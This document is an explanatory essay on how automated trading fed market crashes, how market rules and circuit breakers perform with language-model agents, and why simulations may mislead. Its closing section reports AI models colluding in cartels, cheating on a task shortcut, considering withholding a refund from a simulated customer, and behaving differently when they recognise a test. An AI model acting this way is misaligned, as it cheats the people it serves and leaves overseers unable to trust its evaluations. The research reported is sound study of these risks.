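Rule-based programs have already contributed to several market crises. In October 1987, programs sold shares because prices had fallen. In August 2007, computer-driven funds that owned the same shares sold them in the same week. On May 6, 2010, one large automated sale hit a market that was running out of buyers.

### When selling causes more selling

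Many pension funds in 1987 used portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a computer model sets how much of a fund to keep in shares and how much in cash. When share prices fall, the model calls for the fund to sell shares to limit further losses. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated that year's crash, reports that $60–90 billion of shares were under portfolio insurance. A typical model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall.

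With $60 billion insured, a 10% fall would therefore lead to sales of $12 billion, or $1.2 billion for each 1%. What happens next depends on the price impact of those sales. If each $1 billion lowers the market by 0.5%, a 1% fall causes a further fall of 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6%. If each $1 billion lowers the market by 1%, a 1% fall causes a further 1.2%. Suppose bad news starts the process with a 5% fall:

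| Round | Sales (0.5% impact) | Further fall | Sales (1% impact) | Further fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.0 billion | 3.0% | $6.0 billion | 6.0% |
| 2 | $3.6 billion | 1.8% | $7.2 billion | 7.2% |
| 3 | $2.2 billion | 1.1% | $8.6 billion | 8.6% |

With the smaller impact, the loop dies out after a total fall of 12.5%. With the larger one, each round is worse than the last until the insurers run out of shares or enough buyers appear. The general condition uses the same *r* as Meng and Chen's formula:

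*r* = sales caused by a 1% fall × percentage fall caused by each unit of sales

The loop dies out if *r* is below 1 and grows if *r* is above 1. In this example, *r* equals 1 at an impact of about 0.83% per $1 billion. The calculation simply adds the percentages and leaves out everyone except the insurers.

A loop can also start out harmless and become dangerous. If the first price falls frighten buyers away, each sale moves the price further, and *r* may rise above 1 even though no agent has changed its rule. Buyers who step in because they think shares have become cheap make each sale move the price less, which lowers *r*.

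### October 1987: insurers who could not sell fast enough

On Wednesday, October 14, the US government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than investors had expected. Members of Congress also proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Interest rates rose, and the shares of takeover targets fell, followed by the rest of the market.

Insurers responded mostly by selling index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because this was faster and cheaper than selling hundreds of shares. Their sales pushed the futures price below the price of the shares. Other firms then bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, a trade known as index arbitrage. These trades spread the fall in prices from the futures exchange in Chicago to the stock exchange in New York.

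| Day | Change in the Dow Jones index | Insurers' futures sales |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, October 14 | −95 points | $0.5 billion |
| Thursday, October 15 | −57 points | $1.0 billion |
| Friday, October 16 | −108 points | $2.1 billion |
| Monday, October 19 | −508 points | $4.0 billion |

By Friday evening the market had fallen about 10%. According to their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion in response, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that more sales were coming. Some sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply after the insurers' sales pushed the price down.

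On Monday, so many people wanted to sell that many shares didn't open for trading in the first hour. After a brief rally, portfolio insurers sold about $1.3 billion in futures and $900 million in shares between 11:40 a.m. and 2:00 p.m., and the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950. By then the exchange's electronic order system was so slow that many arbitrage firms, which had been buying futures, stopped trading. Without their buying, futures fell even further below the price of shares, which made shares look expensive and discouraged buyers. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes and ended the day down 22.6%.

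At 12:15 p.m. on Tuesday, the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading, which shut out most of the insurers, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, so did the insurers' sales, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This suggests that the insurers were driving prices down, but the suspension also removed the cheap futures that had been drawing buyers away from shares, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the insurers' selling.

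### How much of the fall did portfolio insurance cause?

The Task Force concluded that selling by insurers and a few mutual funds, and by traders who anticipated it, turned an ordinary decline into a crash. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988), which regulates US futures markets, disagreed. It argued that this "cascade theory" describes at most a brief adjustment between futures and share prices, and that this adjustment is a result of a change in the market's overall level, not its cause. The *Final Report* (1988) for the Chicago exchange added that part of the gap between futures and share prices was an illusion, because trading delays had left some reported share prices out of date.

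The insurers' sales of nearly $6 billion on Monday were about 15% of the $41 billion traded in shares and futures that day, a large share but far from a majority. London's market had also fallen 10% by midday, before New York opened, although some of that fall was delayed from Friday, when a storm had closed the market. Even after a record rise on Tuesday, the Dow was about 27% below its level a week earlier. Prices would probably have recovered more if insurers had merely pushed them below what investors thought shares were worth.

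In a 1991 book quoted in *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, the economist Merton Miller mentioned a possible link between the two explanations. Some observers believed that the public couldn't tell the insurers' sales from those of informed investors. If so, sales that carried no information could have persuaded other people that shares were worth less. Those who then sold would have been herding, while the insurers were following correlated strategies.

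### August 2007: the same shares in many funds

The funds that lost heavily in August 2007 had tried to protect themselves against a general fall in the market. They bought shares their models rated highly and sold short an equal value of shares their models rated poorly. (To sell short is to borrow a share and sell it, hoping to buy it back later at a lower price.) If the whole market fell, gains on the shares they had sold short would offset losses on the shares they had bought.

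The funds' losses began on August 7, although the market as a whole rose that day and the next. Within a week, newspapers reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month at some of the most successful funds. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If the bank's risk model had been right, even one such day would have been almost impossible.

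The funds kept their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, looked for traces of their trading in share prices. They simulated a simple strategy that buys yesterday's losers and sells yesterday's winners short. With *N* shares, its position in each one is:

position today = −(1/*N*) × (the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday)

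The strategy buys a share that fell 2% yesterday while the average share didn't move, and profits if the price bounces back. But if the share fell because a large fund had begun to sell its holdings over several days, the price keeps falling and the strategy loses money. It also loses on the shares the fund had sold short, because the fund is buying them back and pushing their prices up. A sudden run of losses is therefore a sign that somebody may be selling off a portfolio.

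| Date | Simulated strategy | With 8:1 leverage | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

The third column is closer to what real funds experienced. With 8:1 leverage, a fund owns $4 of shares and is short another $4 for every $1 of its capital.

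Khandani and Lo inferred a forced sale partly because nothing in the wider market explained the losses on August 7 and 8. The rebound on August 10 is stronger evidence, because prices would probably not have recovered so quickly if bad news had reduced what the shares were worth. The losses were also largest among medium-sized companies, which such funds probably preferred because shares in small companies are hard to trade in bulk and shares in large ones offered little profit. Khandani and Lo suggest that a fund or bank with losses on mortgage investments needed cash and sold these shares because it could sell them quickly. They call this hypothesis tentative because they did not see the funds' trades.

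### How one fund's sales became another's losses

The funds searched the same historical data for patterns, found many of the same ones and often used the same commercial software to measure risk, so they could end up with similar holdings without watching each other. Each fund spread its money over hundreds of shares, but this gave little protection when other funds had chosen the same shares.

Borrowing then turned losses into further sales. Suppose a fund has $1 of its own capital and borrows $3 to buy $4 of shares. If the shares fall 1%, it has $3.96 of shares and 96 cents of capital. To return to $4 of shares per $1 of capital, it must cut its holdings to $3.84, so it sells 12 cents' worth, or 3% of its original holdings. A fund that holds $8 of shares per $1 of capital would have to sell 7%, and one with no debt wouldn't have to sell anything. The more a fund borrows, the more it must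 sell for each 1% fall, which raises *r*.

The funds had a reason to borrow more each year. The simulated strategy's average daily return, before extra leverage, fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006 as more money went into similar trades. To match its 1998 returns, a fund needed almost four times as much leverage by 2006. Hall described the same process in his warning about crowded strategies. In August 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management was losing heavily in other markets, the simulated strategy was barely disturbed.

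In a follow-up based on individual trades, Khandani and Lo (2008) found signs that the selling had begun in July. They identified bursts of it on August 1, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and on August 6, from the opening until 1:00 p.m. Their simulations suggest that market makers cut back from August 8, leaving the funds with fewer buyers when they needed more.

A fund that followed the simulated strategy with 8:1 leverage and kept its positions all week would have lost only about 2% (the sum of its daily returns). If it had halved its positions on Thursday night, it would have missed half of Friday's rebound and lost about 14%. But a fund could keep its positions only if its lenders would wait, and nobody knew on Thursday that prices would recover the next day.

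### May 6, 2010: contracts that nobody wanted to keep

Traders were already nervous on May 6, 2010, because of economic news from Europe. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), which its staff prepared with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), covers what became known as the flash crash. It happened in this order:

1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
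2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers. They rarely keep what they buy, so they soon resold the contracts, often to each other.
3. By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Shortly before 2:45:28, high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 that they had bought earlier. Offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning, and the price was 5.1% lower than at 2:32.
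4. The exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. The price then steadied and rose 6.4% in the next 23 minutes.

The resales may have made the program sell faster. If 1,000 contracts change hands once in a minute, the program tries to sell about 90 in the next. If traders pass the same 1,000 contracts around five times, it tries to sell about 450, although nobody new wants to own them. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day.

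The fall spread to individual shares and to funds that trade like shares, and some of these recovered later than the futures did. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors' orders, including orders to sell automatically if the price fell to a set level.

### Did high-frequency traders cause the flash crash?

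In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every trade in these futures on May 6 and the three days before. The records identified the account behind each trade, so the researchers could pick out 16 high-frequency traders among more than 15,000 accounts. They then checked how these traders' holdings moved with the price, second by second.

The relationship didn't change significantly while prices were falling. On May 6 and the earlier days, the 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, so the high-frequency traders couldn't have absorbed the difference without taking much larger risks than usual. Slower market makers did change their behaviour.

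That doesn't clear the high-frequency traders completely. On the three ordinary days, they made about 34% of the sales in which a seller accepts the best available offer to buy. For the last 100 contracts before the price dropped, their share was 55%. They often took the last good price and left slower traders with a worse one. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse, because this habit, which slightly speeds up price changes on a calm day, can deepen a fall when buyers are scarce.

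Others put less blame on the large sale. Nanex, a data company cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, argued that the program never accepted other traders' offers and only waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, however, studied the sale and found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. They suggest that arbitrage between the futures and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs that, hours before the crash, market makers were at unusual risk of trading with better-informed traders. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders on the day of the crash that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year.

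These explanations can be combined. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit. Prices began to recover when the program still had more than half of its contracts left to sell, so the size of the sale can't be the whole explanation. A shortage of buyers explains the recovery better, because the pause gave buyers time to return.

### One firm's mistake

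On August 1, 2012, a piece of old code at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, began sending unintended orders after the firm had installed new software incorrectly. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million.

Knight's losses didn't depend on a feedback loop. The faulty program would have kept trading even if no other agent had responded to the price changes it caused, and the problem ended when Knight switched it off. In 2007, by contrast, switching off one fund's program would not have removed the pressure on other funds to sell.

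### Would newer agents repeat these failures?

| Episode | Herding | Correlated strategies | Shared holdings | Vanishing liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | Possible | Yes, among insurers | Less important | Yes |
| August 2007 | No clear evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes, from August 8 |
| May 6, 2010 | No clear evidence | Possible, among high-frequency traders | No clear evidence | Yes |
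| Knight Capital | No | No | No | No |

None of these episodes involved language models, and there is little evidence that learning agents drove them, so any lesson for newer agents is an inference. The 1987 portfolio insurers assumed they could sell quickly at close to the current price, which was reasonable for one fund but not for all of them selling at once. A learning agent could make the same mistake if its training data came from quiet years in which its own sales never moved the price. Language-model agents could also make it if many owners told them to protect a portfolio from losses. If these agents read that other funds still had to sell, they might try to sell first, as some traders did in 1987.

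However, an agent that can read text could learn why somebody is selling. Miller thought buyers might have come forward sooner if insurers had announced their sales in advance. A language-model agent could take such an announcement into account at once, though it would need some way to tell whether the announcement was true.

The events of 2007 suggest that a regulator should compare what agents own as well as how they respond to news. Two agents built on unrelated models may buy the same shares if they learn from the same price history. They could react differently to a news story in a test, but both have to sell when another fund's sales lower the value of their holdings.

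The flash crash suggests that a test on a calm day may miss a dangerous agent, because the high-frequency traders traded in much the same way on May 6 as on the days before. A market-making agent might also learn to stop buying when prices fall quickly, since this protects its profit. But a language-model agent handling the $4.1 billion sale might have done better than the program that executed it. It could have noticed that the price was collapsing without any news to explain it, and stopped to ask its owner whether to continue.

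## Which market rules change the outcome

A budget rule was enough to make Gode and Sunder's market efficient, even though its traders acted at random and had no motives. Instructions alone did not stop collusion in *Institutional AI* or bankruptcies in Karten and colleagues' most competitive markets. If rules generally matter more than instructions, regulators could get good results from agents whose motives they can't inspect or change. They would still have to choose carefully, because some rules make matters worse.

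### Preventing cheats or punishing them

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight sets of rules in a simulated barter market. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods. Making a unit took 1 point off an agent's score, and the unit was worth 3 points to an agent that produced a different good. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one of each of the other goods gained 6 − 2 = 4 points. But an agent that received an offer could also take the goods and deliver nothing. The instructions told every agent to maximise its own points and said that it had no obligation to cooperate.

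The agents could send messages in all eight versions, and seven of the versions each added one rule or institution. Each version ran for 200 rounds. Four disruptive agents that never delivered joined after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150. The table gives the average points an honest agent earned.

| Version | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All rounds |
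|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the swap if both sides ask it to | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents can cut ties with cheats and seek new partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends agents that behave badly | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No further rule | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays 6 points | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
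| Public reputation | Everyone sees a score based on each agent's past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | Agents pay 1 point to file a complaint against a cheat | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Private punishment | Agents can pay 1 point to take 3 from another agent | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation did best because neither side can cheat once both have handed a swap to the mediator. It was also free and took a single step. The agents used it for 58% of their trades. Ng and Shen report no cheating in the other trades, perhaps because agents took a partner's refusal to use the mediator as a warning.

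The rules that punished cheats afterwards put much of the cost on honest agents. Each agent preferred to let others pay for private punishment, and the court's fees discouraged complaints. Contracts failed because agents rejected or ignored about 30% of them and broke 21% of those that came due. Agents with contracts completed only about a fifth as many trades as agents with messages alone.

The selfish agents also traded profitably when the market had no rules beyond messaging, and four of the seven additions left them worse off. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the smaller differences could be chance. They later replaced the disruptive agents in the mediation market with language-model agents instructed to sabotage it. The most effective of six sets of instructions cut honest agents' earnings by 13%, but the first set raised them by 14%. Ng and Shen think those saboteurs gave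 honest agents more partners to trade with, but the increase could also be due to large variation between runs.

A mediator enforces whatever the two sides agree on. That was enough here because every completed swap created surplus. But two rival sellers could use the same service to enforce a minimum price, which would remove the temptation to undercut that makes cartels fragile, so a mediator in a real market would have to refuse some agreements.

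### When openness and honesty backfire

All of Ng and Shen's honest agents had the same selfish instructions, so their experiment can't show how much motives matter. *When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) varied both rules and instructions. In Diagon, its simulated job market, 25 agents from five model families hired each other for tasks such as writing code and analysing data. The agent that posted a job chose among the bids, inspected the finished work and decided how much of the price to pay, with a minimum of half. Future partners could see both sides' payment records.

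Agents in this market ended up with 3.2 times the wealth of agents that did all their own jobs. But about 42% of transactions ended in disputes, and the rate showed no sign of falling. Employers could tell excellent work from obvious failure, but their payments for work in between had little to do with its quality. Since an agent's reputation consisted of these payments, a contractor could lose both money and reputation through an employer's mistake.

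The evidence that reputation systems help is weak. Agents with better reputations tended to be richer, but skill would probably have produced both the wealth and the good reputations even if nobody had looked at the records. Liu and colleagues never removed reputation while keeping everything else the same, and Ng and Shen's agents did slightly worse with public scores than without them.

When the agents could see which model family their partners belonged to, the share of trade between families fell from 86% to 67%. An agent that chose partners at random would trade outside its family about 83% of the time, since 20 of its 24 possible partners belonged to other families. Knowing partners' families led agents to favour their own, even when an agent from another family had the right skills.

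The agents' instructions also changed the results. Agents told to be honest had more disputes because they were franker about poor work. Agents told to be adversarial mostly stopped trading outside their own family. The rules stayed the same throughout these changes, so Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the surplus comes from the rules and not from the agents. They also ran each variation only once.

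One variation bears on Coase's argument about the cost of making deals. The researchers had made every job ten times larger, and when they removed that increase, agents went bankrupt because they spent more on thinking about deals than they earned from them. Language models make negotiation cheap but not free, so some very small bargains may still not be worth making.

### Auctions that remove the prize for speed

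Changing the rules might also end latency races, which happen because most exchanges handle orders one at a time. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then match them at the single price where supply equals demand.

Suppose a market maker is offering 400 shares at $50.10 when news raises their value to $50.13. The market maker can cancel the offer at any time before the next auction. A rival that is faster by a ten-thousandth of a second benefits only if the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before the auction, which happens about one time in a thousand. Even then, the rival must outbid everyone else who has seen the news. If several programs each want all 400 shares, they push the price up to about $50.13, and the market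 maker loses almost nothing.

The single price would also defeat a sandwich attack if all its trades fell in the same batch. The bot would buy and sell at the same price, so it couldn't profit from the customer's order.

Budish and his co-authors found evidence that faster technology would not end the races. They studied brief gaps between the prices of S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index. As traders became faster, the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from exploiting one hardly changed.

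The evidence for batch auctions is weaker. Aquilina and colleagues' estimate of the savings compares a real market with a hypothetical one. Taiwan's stock exchange used to match orders every few seconds but switched to continuous trading in 2020. In Europe, the exchange operator Cboe runs batch auctions beside its continuous market, but a market maker that stays in the continuous market still has to race. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections and data, so they have a reason to keep the races going.

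Batches this short would do little about language-model agents that all decide to sell. Such agents can take minutes to decide, and the danger is that hundreds of them make the same decision in that time.

### How many agents it takes to cause a crash

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* measures this danger. The researchers first recorded how three language models responded to different prices and headlines, then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made the same choices. Each agent held 300 shares worth $100 each and made a decision every four minutes. After a fake headline about an official investigation, each agent usually sold all its shares in a single order.

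With 100 agents that behaved like DeepSeek's model, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs. That share rose to 30% with 150 agents and 92% with 200. With 300 or more, the price fell that much in every run, whichever of the three models the agents copied. Two hundred agents together own 60,000 shares, but a trader who sold 120,000 over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%, because other traders had more time to buy.

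These numbers apply only to a market of this size. In a market ten times as deep, it took about 3,000 agents to make a crash nearly certain. Timing also mattered. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs, but 600 caused one in 97%. Mixing the three models gave almost no protection against a crash after the headline, since all three tended to sell on it.

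### Circuit breakers that come too late or too early

A circuit breaker, such as the five-second pause in the 2010 crash, stops trading when prices move too far. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops all share trading for 15 minutes. Under a separate rule for individual shares, a large company's share can't trade more than 5% away from its average price over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

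The researchers tested the second rule and two alternatives that apply only to the agents. The table shows the average fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents, first after the fake headline and then after a large sale by another trader, similar in effect to the 2010 crash.

| Safeguard | Fake headline | Large outside sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| US pause for individual shares | 8.2% | 12.9% |
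| Each agent stops trading after losing 3% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents freeze for ten minutes after a sudden fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |

The US pause never started in 300 runs with the headline. The agents sold over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price, and the price never stayed at the limit long enough to trigger it.

The freeze worked better because a much smaller fall triggered it, but this also caused some false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it stopped DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times. The loss limit worked only because it required agents to stop trading. When agents had to sell after a 3% loss instead, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limit, the same kind of feedback loop as in the 1987 crash.

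A circuit breaker may also speed up the selling it is meant to stop. If trading will halt after a 7% fall and prices are already down 6%, anyone who needs cash today has a reason to sell immediately. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On two of the first four trading days, the market hit the first limit, reopened and reached the second within minutes. The authorities then suspended the rule.

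Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including worries about China's currency, so the episode doesn't prove that the rule caused the rush. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and three co-authors, supports that explanation in theory. In its model, the prospect of a halt makes prices more volatile and so makes the halt more likely. But US trading stopped four times in March 2020 under the 7% rule, and the exchanges concluded in their own review that the halts had calmed the market. The second American limit is at 13%, while China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, so US prices can fall much further after the first halt before trading stops again.

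The simulated agents couldn't show a magnet effect, because the researchers had recorded the models' choices without giving them information about any halt. Real language-model agents may have information about the exchange's rules, and one instructed to avoid losses might try to sell before trading halts.

### Making agents sell at different times

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, looked for ways to spread out the selling before a halt becomes necessary. He simulated agents that manage savings for ordinary investors in a market of 20 large American companies, using share returns from 1990 to 2022. Half of the agents cut their clients' shareholdings when prices become more volatile. For example, if the typical daily price movement doubles from 1% to 2%, an agent cuts a client's $60 in shares to $30. These agents all measure volatility the same way, so they sell at about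 the same time. Some agents also halve a client's shareholdings after a 15% loss.

Kohli measured how far the agents' own trades pushed the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The drop was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. It grew roughly with the square root of the agents' share, so four times the share meant about twice the drop.

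This pattern mostly reflects Kohli's assumption that an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. Studies of real trades support that assumption, but it may not hold in a panic. When he instead assumed that price impact rises in proportion to order size and gave every agent the risk rules, raising the agents' share from 5% to 20% increased the loss from 3.1% to 10.5%.

The losses did not depend on how many companies supplied the agents' language models. In the simulation, a model's output mostly moves money from one share to another and leaves the total invested in shares about the same. Agents sell shares across the board because of the risk rules, which don't come from the model.

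That separation is also an assumption, since Kohli's agents are formulas, not language models. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, where language models decided when to sell, mixing three models reduced the fall after the large outside sale from 17.3% to 12.8%. Variety may therefore matter more if owners let language models decide when to cut risk. In Kohli's simulation, variety also limited the damage when false information reached only one supplier's model. The market fell by 1.05% if that model ran 80% of the agents, but by 0.19% if it ran 10%.

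He then tested several remedies with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Remedy | Change in the agents' worst-case effect |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model suppliers instead of one dominant one | About zero |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Cap agents' daily trading once it passes 20% of normal volume | −35% |
| Give agents different risk settings | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

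The combination had no measurable cost to clients, and it cut the effect by 59–70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. Kohli also replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points without the remedies and by 2.5 with them, though the second figure varied widely between runs.

Nobody in the simulation tries to profit from the agents' predictable sales. If an agent takes five days to sell, traders who notice on the first day could sell ahead of it, as some did to the portfolio insurers. Kohli also applied the remedies to every agent at once. A firm that slowed its own sales while its rivals sold immediately would probably get worse prices, so firms may not adopt slower selling unless a regulator requires it. The case for changing the rules rather than the agents' motives is strong here, because every agent is already trying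 to protect its client.

### Who could switch the agents off?

The Bank of England is studying similar questions with language models in Project Logos, a collaboration with the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. The project simulates markets in which AI agents manage portfolios, according to Business Quarter. Breeden said the project aims to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, and that it could also test whether agents' objectives should include public goals such as market stability.

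After a parliamentary committee accused it of waiting to see what happened, the Bank of England told members of Parliament in April 2026 that its tests of AI risks would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*. By October it was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

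Some kill switches already exist. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that European rules require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, and that American brokers must block orders above preset limits. These controls are useful against a failure like Knight Capital's, but less useful when every firm's agent is working as intended.

Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She presented it as something to explore, not as a planned rule. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch without waiting for regulation, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

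An exchange that wanted to halt only AI agents would need to know which orders came from them. Business Quarter reports that financial firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. A halt would also remove any agents that were buying. The ten-minute freeze worked in simulation partly because other traders, who knew that the share was worth $100, kept buying while the agents waited. If agents did most of the buying, a freeze could leave other traders with nobody to sell to.

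## How far simulations describe real markets

Economists simulate learning agents partly because they have few alternatives. Goldstein points out that existing theory can't predict how large reinforcement-learning programs will affect each other, and that no available data show which traders use which algorithms. He considers simulation an adequate substitute. People in a laboratory may act differently because they know it is an experiment, but he thinks this concern is "unlikely to arise" with AI agents because they can't tell an experiment from a real market. However, Andon Labs, which ran the vending-machine simulations, reports that some language models can tell the difference.

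### What a Q-learning agent cannot know

Goldstein's argument holds for the agents he studies. His informed traders look up each order in a table of market conditions, and the table doesn't record whether the market is simulated. If a trained agent met the same conditions in a real market as in training, it would place the same order as in the simulation.

But an experiment can also mislead if its conditions differ from those of a real market. The same order may earn a different profit there, and the agent would then learn a different table. Even modest changes to a simulated market can affect what agents learn. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pricing agents, for example, colluded much less when they had more prices to choose from.

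Real markets will probably include people as well as algorithms. Goldstein expects human traders to stay because they have sources of information that algorithms lack, and he is now studying markets with both. In the simulations he has reported so far, every informed trader is an algorithm.

### Language models that recognise a test

Details in the text a language model reads can reveal that it is being tested. In a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson of Andon Labs described a run in which Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a refund for a defective item because the customer was simulated and couldn't be harmed. If the model would have refunded a real customer, the simulation made it look less honest than it is.

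However, Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easy the conduct is to detect, since fraud is easier to spot than quiet price-fixing. The company acknowledges that this is a guess from one evaluation. If it is right, tacit collusion might well carry over to real markets, where it is also hard to detect.

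Recognising a test can also make an agent too cautious. Claude Fable 5.2 knew the vending-machine simulation from the published paper, according to the Chinese technology site 新智元 (*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, 2026). It recalled that every product had a reference price, a basic sales figure and a set sensitivity of sales to price. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It was partly right, because the simulation does include dishonest suppliers and sudden refund demands. The model placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and finished twelfth with $9,628, while the leading model made $16,484. Andon Labs attributes only part of this result to risk aversion, because Fable 5.2 also haggled weakly and forgot things.

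*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.2 on a task unrelated to markets that had a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, but it suggests that the same simulation could describe one model fairly well and its successor badly.

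In Anthropic's own audits, too, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic doesn't report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Researchers can't correct for the effect without knowing its direction, which may vary. Fable 5 seems to have been less scrupulous because its customers weren't real, while Fable 5.2 cheated less when it had been told about the test.

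Models could presumably also mistake a real market for a simulation. One of Andon Labs' founders doubts that they can reliably tell the two apart, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. An agent that made this mistake might cheat real customers because it believed they didn't exist.

### What simulated markets leave out

In many simulations, the researchers choose how trades move the price. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) had 32 language-model agents trade five American shares through 2024. Every order went through at the historical price, so the agents couldn't have caused a crash even if all 32 had sold at once. This was adequate for testing whether agents change trading styles for the same reasons as people, which was the study's question. Other simulations let trades affect the price, but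 their formulas are based on little data about such agents. Ren and colleagues found that studies almost never measure the price impact of language models' orders.

Simulated agents may also not behave like the traders researchers intend them to represent. Simulations often vary their agents by describing each one's character in its instructions. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, tested this method by making the descriptions steadily more cautious and keeping everything else fixed. In five of six cases, at least one step towards caution led to larger orders. In one simulator, value investors' average order rose from 0.26% of their wealth under the second most cautious description to 2.10% under the most cautious.

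Li and colleagues also found that instructions did not always change how agents traded. Agents told to hate losses tended to stick with a losing style, whichever of four models they ran on, but telling agents to follow the majority had a clear effect with only one model. Simulated traders described as cautious pension funds or excitable small investors may therefore not behave like either.

Small samples are another weakness. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Vending-Bench Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, joined none in four games. A model that colluded in half its games would still collude in none of four about 6% of the time. Opus 5.5 also considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, which is better evidence that it differs from Opus 5. Even so, the finding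 about Opus 5 no longer applied to the newest model after about two months.

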